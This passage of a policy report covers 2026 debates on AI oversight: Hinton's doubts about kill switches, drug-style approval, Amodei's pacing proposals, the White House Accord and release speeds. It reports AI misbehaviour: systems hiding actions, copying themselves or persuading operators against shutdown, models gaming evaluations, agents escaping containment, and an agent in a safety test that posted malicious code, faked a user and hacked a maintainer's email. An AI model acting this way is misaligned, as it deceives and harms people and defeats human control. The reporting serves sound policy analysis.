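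A superintelligence would make the problem worse. It might hide what it was doing, copy itself to places the switch couldn't reach, or persuade its operators to leave it running, the ability that has worried Hinton since 2023. The operators might be easily persuaded if hospitals and power stations depended on the system, because switching it off would then do harm too. Hinton's alternative, which returns to his idea of maternal instincts, is to make AI that "loves us more than itself", according to ZN.ua's *Аварійний вимикач не спрацює* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. He also backed independent audits of models and called for slower development of superintelligence, so he still supported Amodei's general approach and had become more specific about the outside checks.

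Even so, kill switches are worth having. People can still stop today's agents, and a developer that had never rehearsed a shutdown might waste hours in an emergency. Altman said OpenAI was already developing automatic shut-off systems.

Senators were also negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty to avoid catastrophic risks and let federal authorities seek court orders against dangerous models, The News International reported on 17 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that bipartisan safety talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the election. On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*,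 2026). Of all these proposals, theirs is the closest to the statement Hinton signed in October 2025.

### Approval before release

Hinton did like one idea from the Senate briefing. On the podcast, recorded on 6 October, he argued that developers should have to prove a frontier model safe before releasing it, much as drug companies do. A drug company must collect evidence, submit to independent assessment and persuade a regulator, in America the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that a new medicine's risks are acceptable. Huxiu reports that Hinton thought increasingly capable AI should at least move towards this standard.

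This was much more specific than his September endorsement, and it helps answer a question he had left open. In the interview Wood reported, he said it would be foolish to build AI smarter than people before somebody had solved the problem of control, but he didn't say how safe it would have to be. Drug regulators don't demand certainty. They approve chemotherapy that makes patients very ill, because untreated cancer is usually worse. If Hinton would judge superintelligence the same way, he would accept a small enough risk. But he may want drug-style approval only for the models that come before it.

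Amodei's September plan also included checks before release, but he would apply them to models with particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking out of a sandbox. Hinton's proposal would require developers to get approval for every frontier model, which could slow them down considerably. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within about ten months of accepting the application. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing a model every four to six weeks. At that rate, a company would have at least seven newer models ready before a regulator working at the FDA's pace had decided on the first. An AI regulator would probably have to work faster than the FDA, which would leave it less time to find hidden faults.

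Models are also harder to test than drugs, because some can detect when they are being tested and behave better. On the podcast, Hinton worried that a sufficiently clever system might learn from its training how to pass an evaluation, and that researchers would struggle to distinguish this from good behaviour.

The first check may need to happen before a model is released. Hinton said that a model does nothing while it is only a file on a disk, and that the danger begins when a company runs it, which the company has to do to test it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Under American drug law, a company must submit its plans to the FDA before it first tries a drug on people, and the agency can stop the trial. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to show that it can contain a powerful new model before letting it act as an agent, even inside the company.

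Hinton still expected AI development to continue, and he wanted governments to steer it through regulation, taxes and incentives, so that companies made more money by doing what was good for society. He agreed that AI could help people test and monitor other AI, but not that it should decide which risks society accepts. He thought governments might have only one or two years to prepare.

Hinton's reasons for urgency included the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI that automates AI research compresses years of progress into months or less. In a paper on automated AI research published on 28 September, he and his co-authors urged governments to prepare in advance because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). If a company made five years' progress in five months, 12 times the old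 pace, a regulator that took 60 days to notice and respond would be behind by about two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

The researchers cited figures from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so it is less reliable than the company's count of how much code Claude writes. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that last months. Mid-2028 is close to the end of Hinton's one or two years, and a new regulator could easily take that long to hire its staff.

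### A record of escapes

On 13 October Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter about a more immediate danger, AI models that can hack. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing such models and to record containment failures, Constantin reports. Containing a model means keeping it within the computers and permissions its developers allow.

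The records might prove more valuable than the standards. During the summer, the public learned about escapes mostly when companies chose to disclose them. A complete record would let researchers calculate how often containment fails. For example, if there were 12 escapes in a million test runs one year and 12 in ten million the next, the rate would have fallen by 90%, even though the news might report the same number of incidents in both years. It would also give people who estimate the odds of disaster some of the evidence they lack, although escapes by today's agents are only indirect evidence about a superintelligence.

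The body would have to cover testers as well as developers. In Toronto in November, Paul Christiano described an evaluation of Claude by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Field recounts that when a maintainer of the software obstructed the agent, it invented another user to argue that its request was reasonable, and hacked the maintainer's email. Anthropic's earlier finding of no concealment did not cover this incident. The testers worked for a government institute that specialises in AI safety, so less expert developers would probably make similar mistakes.

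Hinton dismissed the kill switch but signed a letter supporting containment, although a much smarter system might get past either. The two views are consistent if he regards containment as protection against present agents. Containment isn't a substitute for solving the control problem, and the standards he supported are for models that can hack, which already exist.

The letter also gives some detail on agreement with other countries, the part of Amodei's plan that Hinton had said least about in September. China and the United States disagree about a great deal, but neither benefits if an escaped agent attacks its banks. Amodei noted with approval that by November the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help the two governments warn each other, but it wouldn't set a standard for preventing escapes or require companies to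 report them.

### Hinton's warnings in October and November

In a Guardian interview published on the day of the letter, Hinton said people had only "a couple of years to adapt" to the "alien beings" they were creating. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*, published on 4 November, reports his view that governments may not regulate AI properly until a serious incident happens. He mentioned attacks that shut down the financial system or cause large power cuts, and feared that a widening gap between rich and poor could tear society apart. He also thought that humanity might have been better off never developing AI, but that there was still time to act.

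Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases, is unlikely to agree that people might have been better off without it. But this disagreement has little effect on what either man wants now, because Hinton doesn't think AI development will stop.

His prediction about a serious incident is more troubling given his warning that people won't get a second chance if AI takes over. An incident would have to be bad enough to persuade legislators and still leave them able to act. The attack on Hugging Face was survivable, and it did persuade several chief executives and many of their employees, but Congress passed nothing in the two months after OpenAI disclosed it. If legislators wait for a larger incident, it could be one that people can't recover from.

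At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in the second week of November, Hinton asked how a relatively unintelligent person could supervise a much more intelligent system. He compared it to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult. He also argued that a system that gives answers people like isn't necessarily pursuing the goals they intended. Christiano told the same audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months".

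If Christiano is right, governments should begin with measures they can introduce quickly, such as rules on reporting escapes and admitting outside evaluators. Drug-style approval for AI would need a law, an agency and tests that don't yet exist. Hinton could reasonably answer that governments should start on it at once because it will take a long time. His proposals range from a register of escapes, which a government could set up in months, to a solution to the control problem, which researchers may never find.

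### The White House Accord

The measures that Hinton, Amodei and American politicians discussed that autumn had not become binding on AI companies by early December:

| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act | blocked on 16 September | proposed |
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | 23 September | proposed |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September | voluntary |
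| International body on containment | 13 October | proposed |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | at work by November | voluntary |
| Amodei's outline of legislation | November | proposed |
| Safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | due by 31 December | voluntary |
| Minimum standards for those companies' internal controls | due by 31 January 2027 | voluntary |

The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump. Its name is confusing because an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind, as Arnold & Porter explained in "What's In A Name?" (November 2026). That usage covers even spam filters. Hinton told the Guardian that Trump's use of the term showed he understood "almost nothing" about AI. The order did not change the legal definition, but someone who hears that Hinton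 wants to ban superintelligence might now think he wants to ban chatbots.

The commitments resemble part of what Amodei had asked for. He wrote in November that the Accord encouraged steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor". Meta and Nvidia took part even though Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had opposed a coordinated slowdown and Jensen Huang, who was running Nvidia in September, had ridiculed warnings of extinction that month. Huang had, however, supported outside auditors. Companies evidently find it easier to agree on auditing than on a slowdown, and the December deadlines don't limit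 how fast anyone trains a model.

The companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so the first auditors may have to start work without knowing what to check. The companies also choose their own auditors, an arrangement that failed at Enron.

The Accord may have some force even though it is voluntary. In June the government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so a company might hesitate to break a promise to the same president. But that pressure depends on what the president wants at the time. A company can't be sure that the White House would put the same pressure on its rivals, so it has less reason to accept a burdensome limit.

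### Amodei's outline for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out five principles for legislation on frontier AI. The first three would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and auditing, and host embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the fifth is to pace the frontier more generally. He would let the government block risky training, and he suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This was considerably more specific than his September call, in which he had not said how much slower companies should go.

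The wait would affect fast development much more than slow development. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build each much stronger model and makes no progress while it waits. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 240 days, cutting the company's speed by a quarter, and a 90-day wait would cut it by a third. If automated research later reduced the building time to 30 days, the same waits would cut its speed by two thirds and three quarters. However quickly AI could build its successors, the company could complete at most about six such models a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

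A company could continue its research with the older model while it waited, so the real slowdown would be smaller. It might also avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps. If a gain of ten points on some index counted as "much stronger", a company could make four gains of three points each and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

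Competition from China would also limit how often American companies could wait without losing their lead. If each wait delayed them by its full length and Chinese labs carried on as before, four 60-day waits or three 90-day waits would use up an eight-month lead. As with his September plan, Amodei would need export controls or an agreement with Beijing to sustain the rule for long.

His outline still doesn't meet Hinton's condition for superintelligence. A company could wait 90 days, learn nothing useful about controlling its next model and then go ahead, unless the government used its power to block the training. Under Hinton's idea of approval, the company would have to show that it should be allowed to proceed. For models short of superintelligence, regulators could combine the two proposals by using the wait to examine the company's evidence.

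### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without the government, called the November plan "regulatory capture" ("AI leaders beg", Axios, December 2026). Regulation can protect large companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million spends a fifth.

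Few start-ups train frontier models, however, so a law limited to those models would spare most of them. The wait's effect on the leading company matters more. Suppose Anthropic is 90 days ahead of a rival. If both have to wait 90 days after each much stronger model, Anthropic keeps its lead. If the rule applies only to a company that advances the frontier, the rival can catch up while Anthropic waits. The first version would suit Anthropic and the second would put it at a disadvantage, so legislators could learn something about its motives from which one it supports.

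Sacks's charge is weaker against outside auditing, since the administration he advises had just persuaded six companies to accept it. Amodei also responded to the suspicion behind the charge, writing that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his framework voluntarily, to show that it believed in the principles, and hoped to formalise those steps. They meet part of the September dare. The harder part would be for Anthropic to hold back a model much stronger than its rivals' without knowing whether they would do the same, and it had argued in June that this would achieve little.

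Hinton, who has no AI company to protect, supports independent audits and approval before release. His support shows that a person can want strict rules for reasons other than Anthropic's profits, though it doesn't make Amodei's version of the rules fair.

### Did development slow?

The autumn's releases show no sign of a slowdown. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October, and Google DeepMind let selected users try Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 58 days after Amodei's essay. Google DeepMind followed with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks according to Artificial Analysis's "Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon" (November 2026). OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra by then.

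The models were also improving. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. "The Epoch Brief" (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra, and ahead of the earlier trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of five points would take a little over four months.

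The companies whose leaders had called for slower progress were still releasing stronger models in quick succession. The releases don't show whether the companies would have moved faster without those calls.

Much of the work on these models probably took place before Amodei published his essay. If a company needs six months to train, test and release a model, a decision to slow down in mid-September will not affect its releases until about March 2027. Stan's September report mentions in passing that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models since the Hugging Face attack. The pause may have covered only the prototype that Altman had already stopped training. If it also covered the larger model that OpenAI began training on 28 August, it could have been the biggest slowdown of the autumn, but November's releases would probably have looked the same.

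No one knows how fast progress would have been without the companies' extra caution, either. Suppose automated research would have doubled the index's growth from 14 to 28 points a year, but that caution held it to 20. Progress would appear to have accelerated, even though caution had slowed it by more than a quarter. Conversely, if a chip shortage cut growth to ten points a year, the companies might seem to have kept their word when the shortage had caused the slowdown.

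Comparing companies that supported pacing with those that opposed it would help a little. But they also differ in staff, money and computing power, and a company that copies the front-runners will slow down when they do, whatever its chief executive thinks of pacing.

The index also moves in jumps. On 8 November the record was still GPT-6 Astra's 169, and a day later it was 174, so an observer could have reached opposite conclusions about the autumn depending on the day they checked. It takes several releases to distinguish a change in the trend from the timing of one model. Public scores also exclude models that companies use only internally, and automated research inside those companies could be speeding up even if releases slowed.

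The companies' own records would be better evidence. Embedded evaluators could find out when each training run began, whether the company delayed it for safety reasons, and how soon the company used the finished model to help develop the next one. Six companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, and those auditors could check the same things if the companies shared their training schedules.
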